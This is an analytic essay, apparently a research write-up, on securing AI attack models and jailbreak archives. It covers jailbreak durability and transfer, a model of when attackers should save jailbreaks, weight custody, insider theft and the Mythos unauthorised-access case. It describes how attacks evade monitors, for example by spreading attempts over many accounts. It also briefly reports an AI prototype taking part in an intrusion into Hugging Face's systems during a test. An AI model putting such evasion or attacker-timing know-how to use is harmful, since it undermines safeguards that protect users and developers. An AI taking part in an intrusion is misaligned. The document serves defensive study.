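If 60.9% of attacks stayed reliable after each new pretraining run, half would be lost after roughly 1.4 runs. The attacks that survive are probably more robust than average, so later runs would eliminate a smaller share of them. The models tested had at most one billion parameters, and frontier models may behave differently.

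Attacks may lose their effect faster when developers are improving their defences. Dziemian and colleagues also reran the contest attacks on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, and 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of those attacks came from contestants who were targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro, which exaggerates the difference. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 known jailbreak methods also generally worked less well on newer Llama and GPT models.

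A newer model isn't always harder to break. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) tracked one jailbreak method on open models from January to September 2025 and found that its success rate stayed stable. Franco's tests broke Anthropic's Fable 5.1 more often than Fable 5.

### Who stays exposed

A leak is most dangerous for systems that were never trained against the stolen attack model. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models it hadn't trained against, and the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Customers who stay on an old model are at greater risk than those who upgrade, and other companies' models may be at even greater risk.

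The best evidence on other companies' models comes from the contest, where attacks that beat a well-defended model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that broke Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern for web agents. On tasks where an injection hijacked GPT-5, other models were also hijacked 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% on tasks where one hijacked DeepSeek-R1.

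This is a reason to worry about an archive from GPT-Red in particular, because GPT-Red trained against some of the best-defended models available. Some of its attacks would probably work only on the defender they were tailored to, as OpenAI's nine-defender experiment showed, but a thief could find the useful ones by trying them.

A leak's usefulness also depends on the type of attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that text strings optimised by a search program on a small Qwen model worked 25% to 36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

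Attacks in ordinary language tend to carry over better to other models, though some developers' models resist them more than others. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), Anthropic's Opus outright refused 26 of 40 jailbreaks developed on an open model and its Sonnet refused 25, while no OpenAI or Google model tested refused more than four.

A generator's success also varies widely between target models. Without further training, Yin and colleagues' attacker broke DeepSeek v4 Flash in 95.4% of scenarios within ten attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 47.3% and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash in 21.8%. Training a product against one attacker doesn't necessarily protect it from another. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, but Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker still broke two models in the GPT-5.6 family.

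### Whether attackers save their best jailbreaks

An attacker with a good jailbreak can use it now or save it for a more capable model, which would be more useful to them. Using it now makes it more likely that the developer will find and fix it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, argues that some attackers may therefore be saving theirs, which would make today's safeguards look stronger than they are.

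The model has three variables. The attacker waits Δ months, the jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, and model capabilities double every *τ* months. The chance that the jailbreak still works after the wait is 2^(−Δ/*h*). Each doubling adds the same amount to its value, so a jailbreak worth 1 today is worth 1 + Δ/*τ* after the wait, if it still works. The expected value is therefore:

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) · (1 + Δ/*τ*)

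Setting the derivative to zero gives the wait that maximises this value:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The essay takes *τ* to be 4.3 months, based on estimates by the evaluation organisation METR of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing. That gives the following results:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value, relative to using it now |
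|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | Nearly 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 |

So an attacker gains by waiting only if the half-life is longer than about three months. If it is six months, the expected gain is about a fifth, and an attacker who needs money now may not accept a 40% chance of losing the jailbreak for that gain.

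The result depends heavily on how value grows. The essay acknowledges that value could level off or grow faster than the model assumes. If value doubled whenever capability doubled, an attacker should wait forever when *h* is greater than *τ* and use the jailbreak immediately when *h* is smaller.

The jailbreak may also stop being useful before a patient attacker can use it. It has to work on a future model, and Chang and colleagues found that many reliable prompts stop being reliable after a new pretraining run. Someone else may also find the same attack in the meantime. Contestants had already used the idea behind the fake chain-of-thought attack in nearly 14,000 submissions to the 2025 contest. Developers are searching too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests,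 and it planned to continue after release.

The model also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once. An attacker who can use it without the developer noticing may do better by using it both now and later. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence.

A thief with a stolen generator has less reason to wait, because they can replace attacks that stop working. They might still limit their use of it to keep the owner from discovering the theft. If an owner suspects a leak, seeing no unusual attacks for a few months is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

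### Limiting the damage

Retraining works best against a stolen archive, because the owner usually still has a copy and knows which attacks to train against, but a stolen generator can adapt to the new defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to ignore injections. One trains the model to give the same answer with or without an injection, and the other trains it to keep its internal activity the same.

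On one benchmark of fixed attacks, 4.4% succeeded against the first method and 29.6% against the second. The team then trained a new attacker against each defended model and tested it on a different benchmark, where 57.4% of attacks succeeded against the first method and 37.0% against the second. The first method was therefore better against fixed attacks but worse against an attacker that could adapt. Retraining can sometimes stop an adaptive attacker too. In the team's jailbreak tests, the second method kept the attack success rate near zero on three of five models. An owner whose attack model has leaked should therefore test the retrained product against a version of the attack model that has been trained against that product.

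Monitoring and account bans help most when *p* is small. An account that makes 2,000 failed attempts is easy to spot, though a thief could make ten from each of 200 accounts instead. When *p* is 0.95, the first attempt usually works, so there is no series of failures to detect. Detectors also go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that they did poorly on jailbreaks newer than their training data. An owner who knows which attacks leaked can at least add them to that data.

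Account bans are less useful against indirect prompt injection, because the victim's account runs the agent and the attacker only needs to plant text. The attacker may still need an account to practise on, which gives the developer a chance to catch them. But Yin and colleagues trained their attack model through public interfaces, and whatever monitoring the developers had didn't stop them.

Other barriers can limit the harm from an attack that gets through. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards assuming that severe harm in biology or cybersecurity takes several successful steps, so a user who gets past one barrier may still fail at the next.

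Other developers can't retrain against attacks they haven't seen, so they depend on warnings from the owner. Such warnings can lead to fixes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find, report and fix attacks. A useful warning would include examples of the stolen attacks, which would create another copy that could leak. Dziemian and colleagues limited that risk by giving each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. They gave the full dataset only to the British and American government AI institutes, and published 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model.

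## Storing an attack model and guarding against insiders

Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a developer has to choose its protections before the model exists. Developers have published little about how they protect attack models in particular. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house and separate from its deployed models, but the main text of the GPT-Red paper gives no rules for how many copies may exist, who may run them or when OpenAI will delete them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company finished an automated red-teaming system in October 2026. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons on the filters that screen for biological weapons. The roadmap does not describe how Anthropic stores the system, though the company withholds some security details to avoid helping attackers.

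The evidence on custody therefore comes mostly from related cases. Developers have described how they protect the weights of their commercial models. Two breaches show where such protections fail. A senior manager at an exploit company stole from his employer for three years, and outsiders used a restricted Anthropic model for several weeks.

### Decisions before training

A developer that only wants routine checks can prompt an ordinary model to attack, which leaves only the prompts and conversations to protect. Training a dedicated attacker makes sense when the developer needs attacks that a prompted model can't find. Training also creates weights that somebody will have to guard for as long as they exist, so the developer should name an owner and set a date for reviewing whether to keep them when it decides to train the model.

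Someone also has to keep a record of the new model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, points out that a developer may never evaluate an internal variant of a public model because nobody plans to release it. The essay recommends a full inventory of internal models and an automatic process to decide which ones need a closer look. Assessors would ask what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it and how it differs from the model it came from. Any internal model that adds risk beyond the company's best public model would get stricter security by default. The essay's examples include models with no safeguards and models that researchers have trained to misbehave. It doesn't mention attack models, but the argument fits them well.

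Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an inventory, but according to the essay, it appears to group variants under the parent model's name, so an internal version of Claude Opus 4.6 counts as Claude Opus 4.6. If a developer listed an attack model that way, the model could easily end up with the security the company chose for a product that still refuses harmful requests.

Separating an attack model from deployed models means using different storage and accounts, and leaving no route by which its weights could end up in a product release. This prevents some accidents, such as an engineer shipping the wrong file or a customer reaching the model through the public interface. Separation is hard to maintain during self-play, because the attacker and the defenders learn in the same training run, and the defenders are often early versions of future products. Everyone who can open that run's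 files can open the attacker's, so strict access rules need to cover the whole run, not only the finished attacker.

### Protecting the files

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in a backup, since a thief who copies the files can't use them without the key. It protects them much less from someone who controls the machine running the model, because ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory while a protected part of the chip works on it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company listed, as a candidate project, a study of whether confidential computing could be used throughout a model's life.

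Keeping few copies helps for a simple reason. If each copy independently has a chance *q* of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* copies leaks is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 1%, a figure invented for illustration, the yearly risk is about 2% with two copies and 18% with twenty. Training software creates copies automatically by regularly saving checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. A late checkpoint of an attack model is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished version. An early one can be valuable too, since an early version of GPT-Red learned the fake chain-of-thought attack.

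In May 2025 Anthropic named four of the controls it had added to protect its weights from non-state attackers. Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, which stops a lone insider or someone using a stolen login. Endpoint software control limits which programs can run on staff computers, making it harder to plant spyware. Change management keeps anyone from quietly altering a system's settings. Egress bandwidth controls cap how fast data can leave the network.

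The last of these works well for large models because their weights are so big. Suppose a developer caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, and a thief somehow gets to use all of it:

| What the thief takes | Approximate size | Time to send it out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack archive of 10,000 attacks, about 400 words each | 25 megabytes | 25 seconds |
| Small attack model, 8 billion parameters | 16 gigabytes | 4.4 hours |
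| Large attack model, 1 trillion parameters (an assumed size) | 2 terabytes | 23 days |

A security team has a fair chance of noticing something in 23 days. An egress cap does little to protect the archive, which is small enough to send as an email attachment. The cap also covers only the network, so it wouldn't stop someone from copying data to a pocket-sized portable drive, which can hold two terabytes.

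Attacks in plain text also tend to end up in ordinary office software, because testers paste them into chat messages to show colleagues or copy them into meeting notes. A news summary, AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), describes how easy that software can be to reach. In October 2026, outside researchers from a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to get into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems, where they could see meeting notes and Slack messages. Anthropic detected part of the activity, closed the access the same day, and said that the researchers had not reached source code or model weights. That's reassuring about weights, but much less so about anything people discuss at work. The archive needs its own protected store, and testers need a way to refer to an attack by number without copying it.

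### The RAND levels and what developers have reached

Much of the discussion about protecting weights uses a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. The scale grades a system by the strongest attacker it can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest |
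| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

The definition of SL5 is weaker than the others. A system qualifies if someone could plausibly claim that it stops such operations.

In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is an outside estimate, not a certification. The essay found that some measures go further. Anthropic has adopted binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only programs on an approved list and which RAND had placed at SL4. Anthropic's egress caps fall slightly short of SL4 because it enforces them in the network, while RAND called for enforcing them in hardware. The essay found less public detail about OpenAI.

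Anthropic's plans for stronger isolation changed twice in 2026. In February it proposed a small-scale imitation of a research environment under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet. By May its staff doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much the isolation reduced productivity. It had not focused on the matching physical security, but it had begun putting some of the controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. The roadmap gives no RAND level for these measures.

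Isolating a commercial model is difficult because thousands of employees and millions of customers need access to it. An attack model has only a handful of users, no customers and no need for constant availability. This makes it a sensible model to isolate first, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a similar case for trying strict security on high-risk internal models first. An attack model needs targets, but a developer can keep it isolated by copying the target into the same environment. This works for the developer's own models, but for a product that depends on live web services, the developer would also have to build imitations of those services.

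### Daily use

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work requires. Very few people who work with an attack model need its weights. A product team usually needs a list of the attacks that broke its product, and a tester needs to send queries to the model for one target over a fixed period. If the tester's access expires by default when the project ends, a forgotten account or a copied key stops working.

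The attack model also uses the developer's systems. GPT-Red can write and run programs, so it needs limits too, and should have no access to its own weights or the archive of its past attacks. Developers already think about their commercial models this way. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that would block a misbehaving model.

Query logs record who ran the model, against which target, and what it produced. After a leak, the owner can use them to work out which attacks to fix. Old records helped Anthropic find cases of unauthorised access during its cybersecurity tests, though its first search missed one. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from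 January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic could not have found the fourth incident without the stored transcripts, but the record of it went unread for about seven months. A thief with query access to an attack model could do a great deal in that time, so a person or a model has to read the logs as they come in. Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

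An attack model is harder to monitor than an ordinary one because its normal output looks malicious, and a filter that flags attacks would also flag legitimate use. Monitors have to look for other signs of misuse, such as a target outside the tester's project, an unusual number of queries, or a user who saves far more results than they report. Logging adds another difficulty because a complete log contains every successful attack. The full text belongs in the same protected store as the original attack archive, while the people who watch for misuse can usually work from names, times, targets and totals.

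Anthropic's prototype for inference verification checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built it to catch anyone who secretly modifies a model. The same technique could show that nobody has swapped in an altered version of an attack model, or help settle whether a suspicious output came from the official copy.

All these controls depend on somebody who enforces them, and that person may be the thief.

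### The Peter Williams case

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds flaws in software and sells exploits for them to intelligence agencies in the United States and four allied countries. Peter Williams had worked for Australian intelligence before he joined one of the firms that became Trenchant. In April 2022 he contacted a Russian exploit broker, Operation Zero, under a false name. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia stated in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that he had taken at least eight exploit components from the company's secure network by August 2025. His contracts with the broker promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he collected about $1.3 million.

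Trenchant kept its exploits on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams had "super user" access to the network and could see all its data, activity and logs, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, published by the security journalism site Zero Day. He copied the files onto a phone or an external drive and carried them out. When FBI agents asked him in the summer of 2025 how a thief might have taken the files, he described this method as the most likely one, and he later admitted that he had used it.

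The FBI caught Williams after the company's internal investigation failed to. In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the internal investigation, which ended with the company firing one of his subordinates, a developer who said he had never had access to the kind of exploit he was supposed to have stolen. Williams signed another contract in June 2025, when the FBI's investigation was well under way, and kept dealing with the broker after agents interviewed him. He confessed in August, when agents showed him the contracts and payment records.

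In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The Department of Justice says he admitted costing his employer $35 million. That figure seems to be his own estimate, since he had told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Prosecutors asked the court to make him repay it, but Zero Day reports that the final order was for $11.3 million.

Some of Trenchant's protections were stronger than those of most AI companies. Here is how the usual controls would have fared against someone in his position:

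| Control | Situation at Trenchant | Effect on Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | In place | None, because he worked inside it |
| Encryption of stored files | Not public | Little, because his access would have included readable copies |
| Careful hiring and good pay | A former intelligence employee who earned over $775,000 in 2024 | None |
| Least privilege | He could reach every product | Fewer tools to steal |
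| No phones, and disabled drive ports | He copied files to a phone or drive | Probably enough to stop this method |
| Two-person approval for copying | Evidently absent, or easy for him to avoid | Strong, if the other person didn't work for him |
| Logs that someone outside the unit reads | He could see all the logs himself | Likely to have exposed him early |
| Independent investigation | He oversaw it | Likely to have ended the thefts months sooner |

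The effective controls in this table all limit what a boss can do. A second approver is of little use if the first approver sets their salary, and a manager can always press for approval by saying that a customer is waiting. The second approver therefore needs to report to someone else, such as the parent company's security department. For an attack model, the head of the red team would have no standing access to the weights. They would request access, give a reason, and lose it after a day or so. This will sometimes delay urgent work, but the head of a red team rarely needs to copy weights in a hurry, so the delay seems acceptable.

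Williams was general manager for only about the last ten months of a scheme that lasted more than three years, so a company that applied these rules only to its top executive would have missed most of the thefts.

Marked copies could have helped to identify him. If each person who opens a file receives a slightly different version, investigators can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. A broker in South Korea was reselling some of the code, so the investigators might have had a leaked copy to check. This method suits attack archives because the same attack can be worded in many ways. The owner can also plant decoy attacks that exist nowhere else and look for them in the traffic to its products. Trenchant could not watch the phones and computers its exploits targeted, but an AI developer sees what people send to its own models. A careful thief could still rewrite the attacks or use them only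 on other companies' models.

The danger from an insider with access to an attack model may be even greater than the Williams case suggests. Operation Zero's contracts included payments for follow-on support, because an exploit can stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw. This gave Williams a reason to keep stealing, and each theft was another chance for someone to notice. An insider who took an attack model's weights would be handing over the means to produce new attacks, so they would need to steal only once and could resign soon afterward.

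### Outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a cyber-capable model that it considered too dangerous for general release. It offered the model to a dozen large partners and about 40 other organisations so they could find flaws in their own software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

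SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account, which relied on an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. According to that account, one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model by combining that person's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that they guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Bloomberg's source also said the group could reach other unreleased models.

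At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. A spokesperson said there was no indication that Anthropic's own systems were affected.

The company reported the outcome in its risk report that August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company found that a handful of contract workers at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and the route had stayed open for several weeks. An outside tip had alerted the company in April. The date, the model and the vendor connection suggest that this is the case Bloomberg described, but the accounts of the method differ. Bloomberg's source described one contractor's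 credentials and a lucky guess, while Anthropic described several contractors and a technical flaw.

Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights. With query access, they could give Mythos Preview any task it did not refuse and keep the answers, but they could not train it further, remove its refusals or keep using it after Anthropic cut off their access. Bloomberg reported that they used it for harmless things, as The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also notes. SiliconANGLE reports that they avoided hacking tasks to avoid attracting attention. If so, the prospect of monitoring restrained them, although they were discovered through a tip.

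The same lapse with an attack model could be worse, because the model's outputs are themselves dangerous. Someone who collected one finished attack a minute for three weeks would have about 30,000. GPT-Red's indirect injections worked on GPT-5.6, one of the better-defended models available, just under 4% of the time on average. At that rate, roughly 1,200 of the collected attacks would work on it, and they would keep working after the owner had closed the account. Even an intruder who used the model only out of curiosity would be producing dangerous material.

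Routine security measures would have limited the contractors' access to Mythos Preview. A key that worked only for their assigned models would have blocked it. A key that expired every day would have ended it sooner, unless the flaw let them fetch a new one. An unguessable address also helps, but it can't replace either measure because people share addresses.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The number of users surely matters, but the weak point in this case was a vendor, not one of the partners Anthropic had selected. Contractors often work on platforms that a company's security plan overlooks. The same August report disclosed that Anthropic had run its contractors'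 chats without its bioweapons filters for eleven months. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that its February report had not treated those platforms as a source of risk, and it raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

Automated judges make mistakes when deciding whether an attack worked, so a developer may well pay contractors on such platforms to check the doubtful cases. Those contractors then read the attack archive, a few entries at a time. The developer can reduce this exposure by keeping the attacks in-house and showing contractors only the target's responses, which are often enough to judge whether the answers are harmful.

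### Keeping or deleting a retired model

When a stronger attack model replaces an older one, the owner has to decide what to do with the old model. The main reason to keep it is regression testing, or checking that a new version of a product hasn't become vulnerable to attacks its predecessor resisted. For example, simple persuasion worked on Claude Fable 5.1 far more often than on Fable 5.

A developer can run a basic regression test by replaying archived attacks on a new model, without the attacker that generated them. But a model can learn to resist fixed attacks and still fail against an attacker that adapts, as happened in the tests by Shah and colleagues. A developer that kept only the archive would too often conclude that a vulnerable model was robust, so it also needs to keep a working attacker, though the newest one is enough.

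A new attack model may not be able to do everything its predecessor could. GPT-Red's developers found that attackers adapt to the defenders they face, so one trained against this year's models may have lost attacks that still work on last year's. Before deleting the old attacker, a developer can run both against the same targets, including older products that customers still use. If the old attacker finds nothing that the new one misses, there is little reason to keep it.

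GPT-Red's high training cost is a weaker reason to keep the model than it seems, because the money is already spent and OpenAI intends to build stronger attackers anyway.

The comparison between the benefit and the risk can be put in a line. If keeping the model is worth *V* a year to its owner, the chance of theft in a year is *q*, and a theft would do harm *L* in total, then keeping it is worthwhile for everyone together only when:

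*V* > *q* · *L*

The owner may want to keep a model that would be better deleted, because it bears only a share *s* of the harm *L* that a theft would cause. It will be tempted to keep the model whenever *V* > *q* · *s* · *L*, where *V* is the benefit of keeping it and *q* is the chance of theft. Suppose the model is worth $5 million a year to the owner, the yearly chance of theft is 1%, and a theft would do $1 billion of harm, a tenth of it to the owner. The owner expects to lose $1 million a year, so it keeps the model, even though the total expected loss is $10 million and everybody together would be better off if the model were deleted. The gap between the owner's loss and the total is likely to be wide for attack models, since the owner has trained its own products to resist them and other companies haven't. Both *V* and *L* fall as the model ages, but *V* probably falls faster, because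 the owner moves on to a newer attack model while plenty of businesses go on running old and badly defended agents.

An owner can also store a model instead of deleting it. After an internal OpenAI prototype took part in breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". Deactivation prevents anyone from running the model through the usual tools, encryption protects the stored files, and the restriction shuts out researchers who could otherwise open them. OpenAI had good reason to keep the prototype, because the research organisations METR and Redwood Research were about to assess how the models had behaved. The prototype was a general model with strong hacking skills, not an attack model in the sense used here, but the same three steps would suit GPT-Red once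 it has a successor. The statement does not cover who holds the key, who could approve reopening the model, or whether OpenAI will eventually delete it.

The stored model's safety depends on those details. If one administrator holds the key, the arrangement has the same weakness as Trenchant's network. An owner can instead split the key into, say, five parts and require any three to open the files, with some of the parts held by people outside the team that built the model. The owner can also schedule the model for deletion on a set date unless someone makes a new case for keeping it. Without such a date, old attack models will tend to accumulate, because someone has to decide to delete each one.

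Preserving evidence is a legitimate reason to delay deleting the model. If attacks that resemble the model's work appear in the wild, the owner will want to know whether they came from a leak, and one way to find out is to compare them with the model's own output. The owner can answer much of that question from the logs and the archive, but these don't include anything a thief might have generated since the leak. Keeping the model in sealed storage for a year or two would be long enough for most investigations.

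Deletion is easier if the owner encrypted everything from the beginning. Destroying every copy of the key then makes all the encrypted files unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. It doesn't affect an unencrypted checkpoint on a researcher's machine or a smaller model that a colleague trained on the attacker's output. The owner also has to decide whether to keep the scenarios, scoring rules and defenders used to produce the attack model. A company that keeps them loses far less by deleting the model, because it could train a similar attacker again. A thief might prefer them to the weights for the same reason.

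## Who may use an attack model

The owner of an attack model can let others benefit from it without handing over the files. The owner can answer their queries, test a system on their behalf, pass on the attacks that worked, or tell them only how often attacks succeeded. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself but gives vetted customers models that can break into ordinary software.

### Five access tiers

| Access tier | What the user gains | What can leak | What the owner can still monitor or revoke |
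|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Unlimited attacks on any target, and a starting point for training a stronger attacker | Everything | Almost nothing; a contract can require deletion, but the owner can't check it |
| Querying the model freely | New attacks on any target while the account lasts | Every attack the user saves | Queries, volume and the account itself, but not saved attacks |
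| Submitting a target for testing | Tests of the user's own system, repeated after each fix | The findings, and whatever the owner learns about the target | Which targets it accepts, how often it tests them and how much detail it returns |
| Receiving the attacks found | Examples to train against | Those attacks, which may work on other systems | Only what it sends next time |
| Receiving a summary | Success rates and weak areas | A rough guide to which products are vulnerable | Only what it puts in the next summary |

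Someone who holds the weights can work unobserved, while someone with a query account has to send every request through the owner's machines. The owner can cap requests, refuse certain targets and close the account. But a user who saves enough attacks could train a smaller attack model on them and keep using it after the account is closed.

For another AI developer, submitting a target is probably the most useful tier of access that doesn't involve handling the attack model. The attack model's owner attacks the developer's product, the developer retrains it, and the owner attacks it again. The second attack tests whether the retrained product also resists an attacker that adapts. A developer who receives only a single batch of attacks can't test this.

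OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service, sold to enterprise customers, for testing AI applications and agents. It also describes Promptfoo, an open-source framework that anyone can use. Customers may submit only assets that they own or have express permission to test. The documentation doesn't mention GPT-Red.

That ownership rule is hard to enforce just by asking customers whether they own the target. A dishonest customer could submit a web address that secretly forwards every query to a rival's product, and would then receive working attacks on that product. The attack model's owner can prevent this by requiring a copy of the target inside a closed environment, or by confirming the request with the target's developer. Open-weight models are harder to handle because anyone can submit a copy of a model such as Qwen, and an attack that works on it threatens every business that runs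 the same model.

A summary, such as a percentage, reveals the least, but a developer can't train a model on it. A summary would suit a customer choosing between products, or a regulator judging whether a launch should be delayed.

### OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-Red

When OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026, it described its automated red-teaming models as "internal-only". It said that keeping GPT-Red separate from deployed models keeps the malicious capabilities OpenAI trained into it away from adversaries, while the deployed models still become more robust. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not hand out GPT-Red, so that people who hijack agents can't use its skills.

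This is a good reason not to offer GPT-Red to the public. Whether OpenAI should let Google, Anthropic or a government institute use it under supervision is a separate question, which the announcement doesn't discuss. One plausible objection is that every outside user makes a leak more likely. Another is competition, since sharing GPT-Red would help rivals catch up on robustness. OpenAI has cited misuse but not competition.

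### Trusted access to cyber-capable models

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which it calls a framework based on identity and trust. Under this scheme, what a model will do depends partly on who is asking. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026) describes how it worked in May. An ordinary user who asked GPT-5.5 to exploit a vulnerable website got a refusal or advice on fixing the site. A member of the scheme could get a technical description of an attack and sample malware, but the model didn't check that the malware worked. GPT-5.5-Cyber also tested the exploit in a simulated attack. OpenAI first offered this model to a limited number of critical-infrastructure defenders, with stricter verification and more monitoring.

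The scheme is now called Daybreak. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that it was divided into two tiers. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Red covers authorised attacks and vulnerability research. OpenAI no longer admits new users to GPT-5.5-Cyber and will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027. Red members can use GPT-5.6 Cyber instead, but need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

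Anthropic's Project Glasswing started with about 50 selected partners and added 150 more in June, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access.

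In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a broader application route with three tiers. Security teams now apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through this route, while biologists use a separate programme. The table compares the current rules of the two companies' schemes.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Blue: organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Defense Access: organisations and individuals |
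| Authorised attacks | Red: approved organisations | Red Team Access: organisations, with up to 75 users |
| Most restricted access | GPT-6 Cyber: Red members with separate approval | Specialized Access: up to 25 users, for testing systems such as power grids |
| Identity checks | Individuals verify their identity and need a physical security key | Individuals show photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; organisations also give a registration number |
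| What the company assesses | Identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely | For Red Team Access, evidence such as accreditation, certified testers or a redacted test report |
| Monitoring | Some safeguards stay on after approval; GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from listed network addresses | Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, with exemptions for some customers |
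| Work for clients | Not under ordinary approval; OpenAI has a separate partner programme | Needs separate approval |

Both companies also restrict access within approved organisations. OpenAI keeps reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation that exceeds its user limit in the developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Applicants for Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will ban long-lived API keys. This should help limit lapses like the one that let contract workers use Mythos Preview for several weeks.

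OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their holders to apply again. OpenAI's support staff can't override a decision, and the scheme isn't available in every region.

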